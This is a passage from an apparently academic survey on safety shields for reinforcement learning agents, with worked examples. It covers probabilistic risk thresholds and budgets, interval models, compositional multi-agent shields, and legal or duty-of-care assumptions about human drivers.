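To prove this, let T(s, a) be the set of next states with positive probability, and let W be the winning region of the safety game with these moves. As shown earlier, an agent that starts in W and takes only permitted actions never leaves it.

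Now take a safe state outside W, and suppose the deletion procedure removed it in pass k. An opponent could then force a violation within k steps, as in the ten-litre tank with D = 3. If p is the smallest positive probability in the model, chance makes each of the opponent's moves with probability at least p, whichever action the agent takes. Under every policy, therefore,

probability of a violation within k steps ≥ pᵏ

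This is more than zero, so no policy is safe with probability one from that state, and a shield must block every action that might lead there. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (2016) proves the same equivalence by giving the opponent control of every random move.

Requiring a safety probability arbitrarily close to one, instead of exactly one, does not make the shield less conservative either. With n safe states the procedure needs at most n passes, so the risk from any state outside W is at least pⁿ under every policy. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) extends this result to teams of agents. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) covers an agent that does not know which of several probabilistic models is correct. Until an observation shows which one is, the agent must guard against every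 move possible in any of them.

Probabilities can matter when the agent has to reach a goal. In the D = 2 tank, the household can keep the level below 7 forever by always drawing 2 litres. But if every draw has, say, a 10% chance of being 0 or 1, an agent that keeps the inlet open below level 7 will reach that level with probability one, because an endless run of 2-litre draws has probability zero. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) calls this almost-sure winning, and reserves "sure winning" for strategies that succeed on every possible outcome. For safety, the two are equivalent, because any violation happens within finitely many steps and every possible finite sequence of moves has a positive probability.

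A probabilistic shield can therefore permit more than the hostile game only if the designer accepts some risk or limits the number of steps.

### A tank with random draws

Suppose the household draws 3 litres from the ten-litre tank with probability 1% and 1 litre otherwise, independently at each step. The hostile game still has an empty winning region, because a 3-litre draw is possible at every step.

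A draw of 3 lowers the level by at least 1 litre whatever the agent does, so five such draws in a row empty the tank from level 5. This happens with probability 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, so every policy has at least that chance of a violation within five draws. An agent that opens the inlet at 8 or below and closes it at 9 has exactly that chance. Level 5 is safe for four draws, even against a hostile household.

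Over an endless run, a violation is certain. Nine draws of 3 in a row empty the tank from any level, and an endless series of independent draws contains such a streak with probability one. But under the policy just described, the average time to a violation is about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ steps. At one step a minute, that is about 360 million years, and the risk in any one year is about three in a billion.

The game correctly classifies every level as lost, since no policy keeps this tank safe forever. But that result doesn't show how long the tank will last, and it is the same for a household that draws 3 litres half the time. With this tank's random draws, each extra litre of capacity multiplies the average time to a violation by 99, whereas a larger tank made no difference in the hostile game.

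When the winning region is not empty, failure may not even be certain from a lost state. Suppose the household that never draws more than 1 litre after a bath has a 1% chance of drawing 3 litres at other times, and otherwise draws 1. The only lost state is the one where the level is 1 and a bath is allowed. If the agent opens the inlet there, it has a 99% chance of reaching the winning region, where it can stay safe for ever, so its total risk is 1%.

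### Comparing the risks of actions

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, built a shield that uses such differences. They give each action a safety value v(s, a), the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits a when

δ · v(s, a) ≤ the lowest value of any action in s

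where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. *Towards Responsible AI* gives an example with δ = 1/2: if the safest policy has a 10% risk, the thesis counts an action with a 20% risk as safe enough.

The threshold is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and an absolute limit would leave the agent with nothing to do. A relative one always permits at least the safest action. These are the safety values in the random tank for a horizon of ten draws:

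| Level | Risk after opening | Risk after closing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million |
| 7 | 1 in 50 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |

With δ = 1/2, the shield permits opening at level 1, which carries a 1% risk. But it blocks closing at level 7, which carries a risk of one in ten billion, because opening there is thousands of times safer. It leaves only one action at each level. An absolute limit of one in 100,000 would permit opening at levels 3 to 8 and closing at levels 5 to 9, but neither action at levels 1 and 2, where the shield would need a fallback.

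If some action has no risk, the relative rule permits only actions with no risk, for any δ above zero. This happened in the experiments of Heck and colleagues. A completely safe policy existed in all their tasks, so the relative shield allowed no risky choices and was as conservative as the classical shield.

Jansen and colleagues look only ten steps ahead. Over an endless run, the probability of a violation is often one, as in the tank example, in which case every action has the same value and passes the test. A short horizon also reduces computation and limits how much errors in the probabilities accumulate.

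They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and has to avoid ghosts. They estimated each ghost's habits from observed play in small mazes. A collected dot earns 10 points and each step costs 1. Clearing the maze earns 500 and getting caught costs 500. These are averages over 300 training episodes:

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
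|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player before it cleared the maze.

In a second test, a fork-lift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other vehicles. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised the average score from −186 to −27.6 and the success rate from 16% to 31%. Shielding eight crossings raised them to 420 and 71%, and covering more places made little difference.

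The shield helped, but neither test included a shield built from the hostile game, so the tests do not show how much of the benefit came from using probabilities. Jansen and colleagues also found that even this shield could hold a learner back, and they temporarily lowered δ whenever the learner stopped making progress.

### Small risks add up

A shield that judges each decision separately can permit a small risk again and again. If an agent takes a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one violation is

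1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely even though the shield permits each one. They calculate the safety value by assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible from the next step on, but it doesn't have to. They considered assuming the worst possible later choices instead, which would give a guarantee but could block every action in some states.

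A short horizon can hide risk in the same way. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests this with shields that normally allow a risk of 5% within the horizon. In one task, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but may end in an unsafe state. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the trained agents had a 40.1% chance of a violation, the same as with no shield. With horizons of 100 steps or more, the chance was zero, and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

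In another task, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Lengthening the shield's horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the chance of a violation from 47.1% to 1.5%, and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. The horizon had much less effect on safety in the other three tasks. A probabilistic shield may thus allow more actions partly because it leaves out risks beyond its horizon, which the designer never agreed to accept.

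### A budget for the whole run

To limit the total risk, a shield has to keep account of the risk the agent has already taken. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a budget. The agent starts with a budget equal to the total risk the designer accepts. With each action, it also states how much budget q(s′) it would keep in each possible next state s′. The shield accepts the proposal if

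- the average of q(s′), weighted by the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), is at most the current budget, and
- each q(s′) is at least the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from s′.

An unsafe state has a risk of 1, so the agent can enter one only with a budget of 1. Since the average budget never rises, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the initial budget. This bound holds during and after training.

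Consider again the household that never draws more than 1 litre after a bath, and suppose the designer accepts a total risk of 2%. The level is 3, and the last draw was not a bath. The hostile game blocks closing the inlet here, because a bath would empty the tank. With the budget, closing is possible if the agent keeps a budget q for the ordinary draw such that

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × q ≤ 0.02

so q can be at most about 0.0101. The agent can close the inlet in this situation a second time, which leaves it with about 0.0001. A third time would need at least 0.01, so the shield blocks it. The total risk is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. Actions that the hostile game permits cost nothing, so the agent can carry on safely after it has spent its budget.

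In the tank with independent draws, the method can help only if the designer sets an end date. Over an endless run, the lowest achievable risk is 100%, so no risk budget below that can be met.

With an exact model, the best policy under this shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit, so the shield itself does not lower the achievable return. If the designer accepts no risk, the shield is almost the same as that of Alshiekh and colleagues. In experiments with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and testing and collected more reward than two standard algorithms for learning under constraints. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly in two tasks where the direct path led through lava.

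### Why no shield allows every safe policy

The classical shield blocks an agent only if the agent might break the rule. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do the equivalent for every model once the designer accepts a risk strictly between 0 and 1.

In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and one that causes a violation, and the accepted risk is 50%. An agent that would take the bad action in only one of the states meets the limit, but an agent that would take it in both always causes a violation. If the shield permits the bad action in both states, it doesn't stop the agent that always causes a violation. If it blocks the action in either state, it restricts an agent that meets the limit. The shield has to decide based on the state the agent has reached, without information about what the agent would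 have done in the other one.

The budget method avoids the difficulty by requiring the agent to specify, before the random outcome is drawn, how it would split its budget between the two states. The agent can assign the whole budget to one of them.

Heck and colleagues construct several shields that observe only the agent's actual choices. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that chance did not lead it into. It never blocks a policy that meets the limit, but it may let an unsafe one through. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible in those situations. It always enforces the limit, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as the classical shield.

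A third kind learns from logs. It starts as the classical shield and goes through recorded choices one at a time, permitting a choice if the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. The table compares the share of actions it allowed with the share the classical shield allowed in the tasks described earlier:

| Task | Agent | Classical shield | 5% risk accepted | 20% risk accepted |
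|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Greedy | 2.0% | 2.0% | 96.8% |
| Corridor | Random | 11.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |
| Battery | Greedy | 77.1% | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Battery | Random | 79.8% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Drone, smaller grid | Greedy | 20.7% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Drone, smaller grid | Random | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Drone, larger grid | Greedy | 16.0% | 25.6% | 74.3% |
| Drone, larger grid | Random | 76.2% | 76.5% | 76.6% |

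Accepting a 5% risk made the shield only slightly less conservative. Accepting 20% allowed most of the greedy agents' actions, but hardly affected the random agents outside the corridor. The random agents probably benefited little because this shield permits choices for one exact history at a time, and a random agent seldom repeats a history. On the smaller drone grid, a version that ignores history allowed 81.2% of the random agent's actions at the 20% limit.

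The shield can also update itself from the agent's behaviour, but only at the end of each episode. If it approved new choices mid-episode, it could allow a policy that exceeds the limit, even though each version of the shield would be safe by itself.

Heck and colleagues also tried a version of Jansen's shield that limits the difference between risks instead of their ratio. In the battery task, this version allowed every action, leaving the greedy agent with a 47.9% risk even when the limit was as low as 1%.

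### If the probabilities are wrong

Unlike the hostile game, all these limits on total risk assume that the model's probabilities are correct. An error in those probabilities can affect the total risk much more than the risk of any single step.

Suppose the chance of a bath on an ordinary step in the tank is still 1%, but after any bath the chance of another on the next step is 50%. The chance of five baths in a row is then 0.01 × 0.5⁴, or about 1 in 1,600, compared with 1 in 10 billion under the independent model. An engineer who checked only how often baths occur on ordinary steps would miss the independent model's error, because that rate is 1% in both models.

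Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observed such failures in experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated the probabilities from samples and built budget shields as if the estimates were exact. When the number of samples was small or moderate, these shields often failed to meet the required level of safety, although the agents tended to earn high rewards.

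Their remedy is an interval model, which gives some power back to the opponent. The designer states a range for each probability, and the opponent chooses a value within that range at every step. The budget rule now requires the average to stay within the current budget for every choice the opponent could make. The guarantee holds if the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

The two kinds of model discussed so far are the extremes of this one. If every range is a single number, the opponent has no choices, and the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. If every possible outcome has a range from 0 to 1, the opponent can make any of them certain, and the model is the hostile game. The worst-case risk is then 0 inside the winning region and 1 outside it, so accepting even a 99% risk doesn't make the shield less conservative.

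In the tank, suppose the chance of a 3-litre draw is at most u, whatever has happened before. For the agent that starts at level 5 and opens the inlet at 8 or below, the worst-case risk over five draws is u⁵:

| Highest chance of a 3 (u) | Worst-case risk over five draws |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2% | 1 in 310 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 32 |
| 100% | Certain |

The draws no longer have to be independent, because the opponent may take the past into account, but the range has to cover the worst case. For the household whose baths come in runs, u has to be 50%, unless the model records the previous draw and gives each case its own range.

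### How cautious are interval shields?

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30% when the designer accepts at most 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% figure and permits it. Collecting more data narrows the range, which may then fall entirely above or below 20%.

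The robust choice does not always produce the safer agent, because a robust shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one it has little data about. In the paper's aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early on. The shield had more data about this route than about the alternatives, so the route looked relatively safe and the shield kept the agent on it, even though a safer one may have existed.

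*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds a robust shield from a fixed dataset and repeats each experiment 1,000 times. In a Pac-Man task, the average result of the worst 1% of runs with the shield was better than the average of all runs without it, at every dataset size. In some tasks, however, more data made the shielded version of the original policy perform worse. As the probability ranges narrowed, more actions fell under the fixed risk limit, and some were poor choices that the extra caution had blocked. The shield also does not account for past risk, so its limit applies to each state separately and not to the run as a whole.

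The 2026 robust budget shield does limit total risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared it with a shield that had the exact probabilities, on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield existed. When one existed, it met the required level of safety but earned lower rewards. As the samples increased, its rewards approached those of the shield with the exact probabilities. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, repeated with three random seeds. That is too few to verify a small risk limit, so the evidence for the guarantee is mainly the proof.

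Using probability ranges still requires knowing which moves are possible, because no number of samples can rule out an unseen move. The experiments therefore assume either that the designer knows every possible move or that each possible move has at least some known minimum probability.

The hostile game relies on such a list too, and leaving 3-litre draws off it is a stronger claim than giving them a probability of "at most 2%". An engineer who cannot rule out baths cannot get a shield from the hostile game with D = 3, but may have good evidence for an upper limit on how often baths happen. A shield based on that limit carries a limited risk under a plausible assumption, while the hostile game removes the risk only under the false assumption that baths never happen.

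When a safe strategy exists, a designer can keep the hostile game for safety and use probabilities only for goals. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* studies specifications of this kind, in which one requirement must hold on every run and another with probability one. In the D = 2 tank, the agent can keep the level between 1 and 9 whatever draws the model allows. It can also reach level 7 again and again with probability one, if smaller draws keep occurring at random. If that assumption is wrong and the household draws 2 litres at every step, the level may never reach 7, but the tank still won't overflow or run dry.

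## What may a shield assume about other agents?

An agent's environment may include another agent with its own shield. The first agent's shield can assume whatever the second agent's shield guarantees, and the designer can enforce this assumption instead of estimating how likely it is to hold.

Suppose the ten-litre tank supplies a household that draws at most 2 litres per step and a garden sprinkler that draws 1 litre whenever its controller switches it on. Together they can draw 3 litres, so an inlet agent that treats both as hostile has no winning state. But the sprinkler's shield could guarantee that the sprinkler stays off at level 1, whatever the inlet does. The draw at level 1 is then at most 2 litres, so all nine levels are winning and 13 of the 18 level-action pairs are safe, as shown earlier. If the sprinkler also stays off at levels 2 and 3, closing the inlet at level 3 becomes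 safe, and 14 pairs are safe in total.

A similar assumption was implausible for the household, but a sprinkler controller can check the tank's level every time.

### Why separate shields are overcautious

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team's reward is highest when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0.

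Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. A central shield that sees both choices can allow all three safe pairs. If each agent has its own shield that treats the other agent as hostile, both shields must block 1, because the other agent might also choose 1. Only (0, 0) is left, and the team loses its best option. If the second agent's shield guarantees that the second agent always chooses 0, the first agent can safely choose 1.

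The second agent loses nothing, since its own shield would have blocked 1 anyway. The gain comes from letting the first agent's shield use that fact.

### Guarantees in a fixed order

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this idea to a longer version of the cruise control task. Ten cars drive in a line, numbered from back to front. The environment controls the front car, and a separate agent controls each of the others. Each agent observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

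If each agent is responsible for the gap in front of it, only the rearmost car has a shield, because any other car might be hit from behind. In this model, such a collision leaves both cars damaged and at a standstill, so they cannot get out of the way if the next car ahead reverses towards them.

The remedy is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it, which is what the shield of the car behind guarantees. In general, the designer splits the safety rule into parts φ₁, …, φₙ, one for each agent, which together imply the whole rule. The method then takes the agents in order. For agent i, it does the following:

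1. It restricts the model with the most permissive shield for φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁.
2. It reduces the restricted model to what agent i can observe.
3. It solves the safety game for φᵢ in the reduced model.

If every agent obtains a shield and the shields are compatible, together they enforce the whole rule. The proof uses the earlier result that deleting moves from a model cannot make a safe strategy unsafe. Agent i's shield enforces φᵢ against everything that the most permissive shield for the earlier parts allows. The earlier agents' actual shields allow nothing more, so φᵢ holds too, and the same argument applies to the next agent.

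The fixed order prevents the circular dependence that Filippidis studied, because agent 1 relies on no other agent and each later agent relies only on earlier ones.

The second step can wrongly treat an observation as safe. Brorholt and colleagues illustrate this with an example much like the one with two choices. An agent that sees only its own choice might count 1 as safe because the pair (1, 0) is safe. If both agents reasoned this way, they could end up at the unsafe pair (1, 1). The method therefore counts an observation as safe only if every full state that fits it is safe.

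### What the division saves

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a single central shield for a platoon of three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the computation complete. When they lowered the maximum gap between cars from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200-metre range, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents in the ten-car platoon could use a copy of it.

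The guarantees also simplify learning. Once no car gets hit from behind, a car's experience depends only on the cars ahead of it, so the agents can train one at a time, starting at the front. The cost in this task is the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds:

| Method, ten-car platoon | Cost |
|---|---|
| Shielded, random choice of permitted actions | 71,871 |
| Shielded, one policy for all nine cars | Slightly below random |
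| Shielded, agents trained one at a time (best result) | 26,435 |
| No shield, standard multi-agent learner (best result) | 16,854 |

The unshielded learner's best policy followed the car ahead closely and accepted the risk of a crash. Its other runs often had a cost above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for unsafe gaps. As in the earlier experiments, the difference between the two best results combines the performance lost to the safety rule with the performance lost to the shields' caution. A central shield might permit more actions than the separate ones, but nobody could compute one for ten cars to check.

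In a second test, ten chemical production units pass material to one another and on to two consumers. No unit's store may overflow, and the two units that serve the consumers must not run empty. One of these two cannot guarantee alone that it won't run empty, because its outside supplier may deliver less than the consumer takes. The researchers therefore extended the second rule to all ten units. The units nearest the outside suppliers can meet it alone, and each later unit relies on the ones that feed it. Computing all the shields took less than a second. Agents trained one at a time reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy and 291 for the best unshielded one.

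The stronger rule forbids states that the original rule allowed, such as an empty store in the middle of the network. Someone also has to devise the stronger rule, and Brorholt and colleagues, who chose the guarantees by hand in both tests, call finding them "an art".

### Coordinating as they go, or dividing a central shield

An earlier method lets the shields communicate while the system runs. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) first describe a central shield that treats all the agents as one player. It checks their joint action and, if that action is unsafe, changes the choices of as few agents as possible. The computation needed to build this shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and in the paper's grid worlds it failed for more than two.

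One approach divides the map into areas and gives each area a shield. To cross a border, an agent asks its current area's shield for permission to leave and the next area's shield for permission to join. If either refuses, the agent stays where it is. Each shield therefore has to allow for an agent that wants to leave still being there in the next step, because the other shield may refuse. Agents sometimes lose time at the borders as a result.

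Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for agents to communicate by computing a central shield and then dividing it among them. In each state, their algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries to add actions for each agent in turn. It accepts an addition only if every combination of the agents' permitted actions stays safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state by itself.

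In the example with two choices, the algorithm might start with (0, 0) and then permit the first agent to choose 1. It must then forbid the second agent from choosing 1. Melcer and colleagues compare this to giving one agent right of way. This keeps two of the three safe pairs, including the best one, (1, 0). The algorithm does not take reward into account, so if it had considered the second agent first, it would have kept (0, 1) and lost (1, 0).

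The loss was small in their tests. With two agents and five actions each, there are 25 joint actions. On a grid, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of them and the divided one 22.07. In a task where the agents have momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. These averages include many states in which the agents are too far apart to collide, so they are a poor measure of the loss in narrow passages.

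Both groups measured rewards on the same four maps. Their learners and training times differed, so the comparison is meaningful only within each pair of columns:

| Map | ElSayed-Aly: central | ElSayed-Aly: by area | Melcer: central | Melcer: divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 93.9 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Pentagon | 88.4 | 84.9 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| MIT | 73.9 | 38.0 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| SUNY | 88.4 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 86.6 |

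No shielded agent collided in any of these tests. Dividing the map into areas lowered the reward on every map, though on ISR the difference was tiny. Dividing the central shield made no consistent difference.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tested two tasks with four agents, too many for a central shield. During 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the first task and about 14,419 times in the second. There were no collisions when each area had its own shield, but in the second task the unshielded agents earned more reward.

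Melcer and colleagues still have to build a central shield before dividing it, so the computation still grows exponentially. Their central shield for the grid, with only two agents, had 71,130 states before they removed duplicates and unreachable states. They also report writing several versions of their environment models with "subtle but serious bugs" before arriving at accurate ones, and agreement among shields doesn't help if they all use the same wrong model.

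### Guarantees that depend on each other

Sometimes no fixed order works, because each agent needs a guarantee from the other. Adalat and colleagues allow this mutual dependence by checking all the guarantees at once. They call a set of guarantees, one per agent, a contract. A contract must imply the overall safety rule, and the agents must be able to keep it.

To test the second condition, they add a monitor for each guarantee to the state and run a version of the deletion procedure. It deletes a state if a guarantee is already broken there, or if the agents cannot all be given non-empty lists of actions such that every combination of listed actions leads to a state that has not been deleted. If the starting state survives, the lists become the agents' shields. The shields depend only on what has happened so far, so no agent has to wait for another to keep its guarantee in the current step.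 The circularity is therefore harmless, because if every guarantee has held so far and each agent picks from its own list, every guarantee also holds in the next step.

In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back. A separate shield for the runner that treats the door holders as hostile must assume they could step off at any moment, so it never lets the runner enter a doorway. Under the contract, the holders stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can cross.

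In three of the six tasks, no ordinary set of separate shields existed for the chosen safety rule. In the other three, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using separate shields, and nearly as much as a single learner that controlled all the agents. These results come from three runs per setting.

Many contracts can be safe but not equally useful, so the method builds a library of them before training and lets the agents try each for a few episodes at a time. In the platoon task, it checked 12,001 contracts and found 22 that worked. Because every contract in the library is safe and the agents switch only between episodes, trying a bad one lowers reward but does not compromise safety. The agents can in principle find the best safe policy if a contract in the library permits it, but may miss it otherwise.

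All these methods require every agent to run its shield. If one car in the platoon has a human driver, the car in front of it loses the guarantee it relies on.

### How far behind another car is safe?

People do not have shields, so an assumption about them needs another basis. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, look to the law for one. They consider a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other cars. Any of these could swerve into it, and the car can do nothing to rule this out. In a game against hostile drivers, this state is outside the winning region, and avoiding every such state would mean "staying in the parking lot".

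Human drivers face the same danger, but the law does not expect them to prevent every crash. It imposes a duty of care, which requires them to take reasonable care towards anyone their actions could harm. Drivers therefore prepare for a reasonable worst case rather than everything others could physically do. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns this duty into formulas. It is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

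The simplest formula gives the safe following distance on a single lane. The front car may brake suddenly at up to B. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or more, where b is smaller than B. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars.

During the response time, the rear car covers at most v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of at most v_r + aρ. Stopping from that speed takes (v_r + aρ)²/(2b). The front car stops after v_f²/(2B). The gap at the start must therefore be at least

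d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because, in the worst case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. If the rear car starts slower, the gap grows until the speeds are equal. After that, the front car is slower because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped.

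Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response takes 1 second, a is 3 metres per second squared and b is 4. The rear car covers 31.5 metres while responding, reaches 33 metres per second and needs another 136.1 metres to stop, for a total of 167.6 metres. The required gap then depends on how hard the front car may brake. The last column gives the traffic a lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly this gap:

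| Hardest braking assumed (m/s²) | Front car stops after | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.0 m | 92.6 m | about 1,110 |
| 8 | 56.3 m | 111.4 m | about 930 |
| No limit | 0 m | 167.6 m | about 630 |

If the rear car assumes no limit on how hard a car ahead can brake, it has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this does not allow a normal flow of traffic.

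Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 92.6 metres on the assumption that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², but the front car brakes at 8. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h. This happens only if the rear car accelerates at the full rate throughout the response time and then brakes at only 4. If it had held its speed while responding, it would have stopped with 6 metres to spare. A pessimistic assumption about one quantity can therefore make up for an optimistic assumption about another, although the safety proof no longer applies.

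RSS makes the rear car responsible for the gap, as in the platoon. If the front car also had to speed up whenever another car approached from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. Because only one car is responsible for each gap, a car can work out its limits for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in a theorem prover and proves that it prevents collisions in the direction of travel.

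If everyone follows the rules and no car exceeds the assumed limits, there are no accidents. The rules work like a contract among all drivers, but no shield enforces it on human drivers.

### Who decides what is foreseeable?

Choosing 6 or 8 for the front car's braking is a trade-off between safety and traffic flow, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make that choice. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, already covers part of the question. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that a safety model for automated driving must consider.

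The standard gives developers a shared list of behaviours to allow for, such as the braking of a car ahead. According to IEEE, complying with it does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, April 2025), describes how to find suitable values for the assumptions, update them as a situation unfolds and check them against the safety model's output.

IEEE 2846 is still active, and an amendment extends it to more scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer.

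A shield may also assume that other road users obey traffic law. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, even though other road users may do anything the traffic rules permit. This guarantee is much weaker than one that covers everything they could physically do, but it still covers far more than a single prediction, since a driver at a junction may lawfully turn, go straight on or stop.

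The software checks the car's plans while the car drives, because nobody could list and verify every traffic situation in advance. An ordinary planner proposes a path, and the software tests whether it is legally safe. If a situation becomes critical, the car follows a fallback the software has prepared. Like a shield placed after a learner, the software does not depend on how the planner works.

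The researchers tested the layer in critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored other road users. According to the university's press release (TUM, 2020), in simulations the layer did not worsen driving performance and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies.

The test with the unaware planner is strong evidence that the layer can keep the car safe without the planner's help. The performance finding is harder to generalise, because a recording fixes what other road users did and cannot show how they would react to a car that brakes more often than a human driver. Recorded scenes also do not show how often other people will break the rules the guarantee depends on.

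### The freezing robot

A robot that assumes too little about people may not move at all. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) reports that in dense crowds, once the surroundings become complex enough, existing planners classify every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. The paper calls this the freezing robot problem.

Trautman and Krause conclude that uncertainty about where people will go has little to do with why a robot gets stuck in a crowd, even though a planner that allows for many possible paths leaves itself less room. Suppose people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder in a corridor. If the robot plans as though they will not react to it, it finds no gap, however precisely it predicts their steps, so better sensors and more data would not help.

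Pedestrians step aside for one another. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, argue that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this cooperation. Their method predicts the paths of the robot and the people as dependent on each other, so it can account for gaps that open when someone makes room. They studied how cooperation affects navigation in 488 runs through dense crowds.

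The missing assumption is about how people respond to the robot. This problem differs from the one in the coarse models discussed earlier, where a finer grid could restore a lost action. Adding such an assumption also differs from lowering a limit on how fast people may walk.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same problem in driving. A cautious car might change lanes only if no other driver would have to adjust. In heavy traffic, a large enough gap may never appear, so the car would wait indefinitely and block its lane. They reject this rule as overcautious because in most societies a driver may expect others to adjust a little.

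### What people will do, or what they may be blamed for

An assumption can describe how people are likely to behave or what they can do without blame. These often differ. Many drivers exceed the speed limit, so an assumption that people obey the law may be too optimistic. It may also be too pessimistic, because it allows for lawful behaviour that is rare, such as a pedestrian standing in front of a delivery robot for an hour.

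The best case for using blame is the car surrounded on the highway. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) argues that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is neither meaningful nor possible. A designer therefore has to ignore some of the things other agents could do, and a principled choice is to ignore behaviour that would make the other party solely responsible for the accident. The car can then move with the traffic and still guarantee, over the next second or two, that it will not cause a collision.

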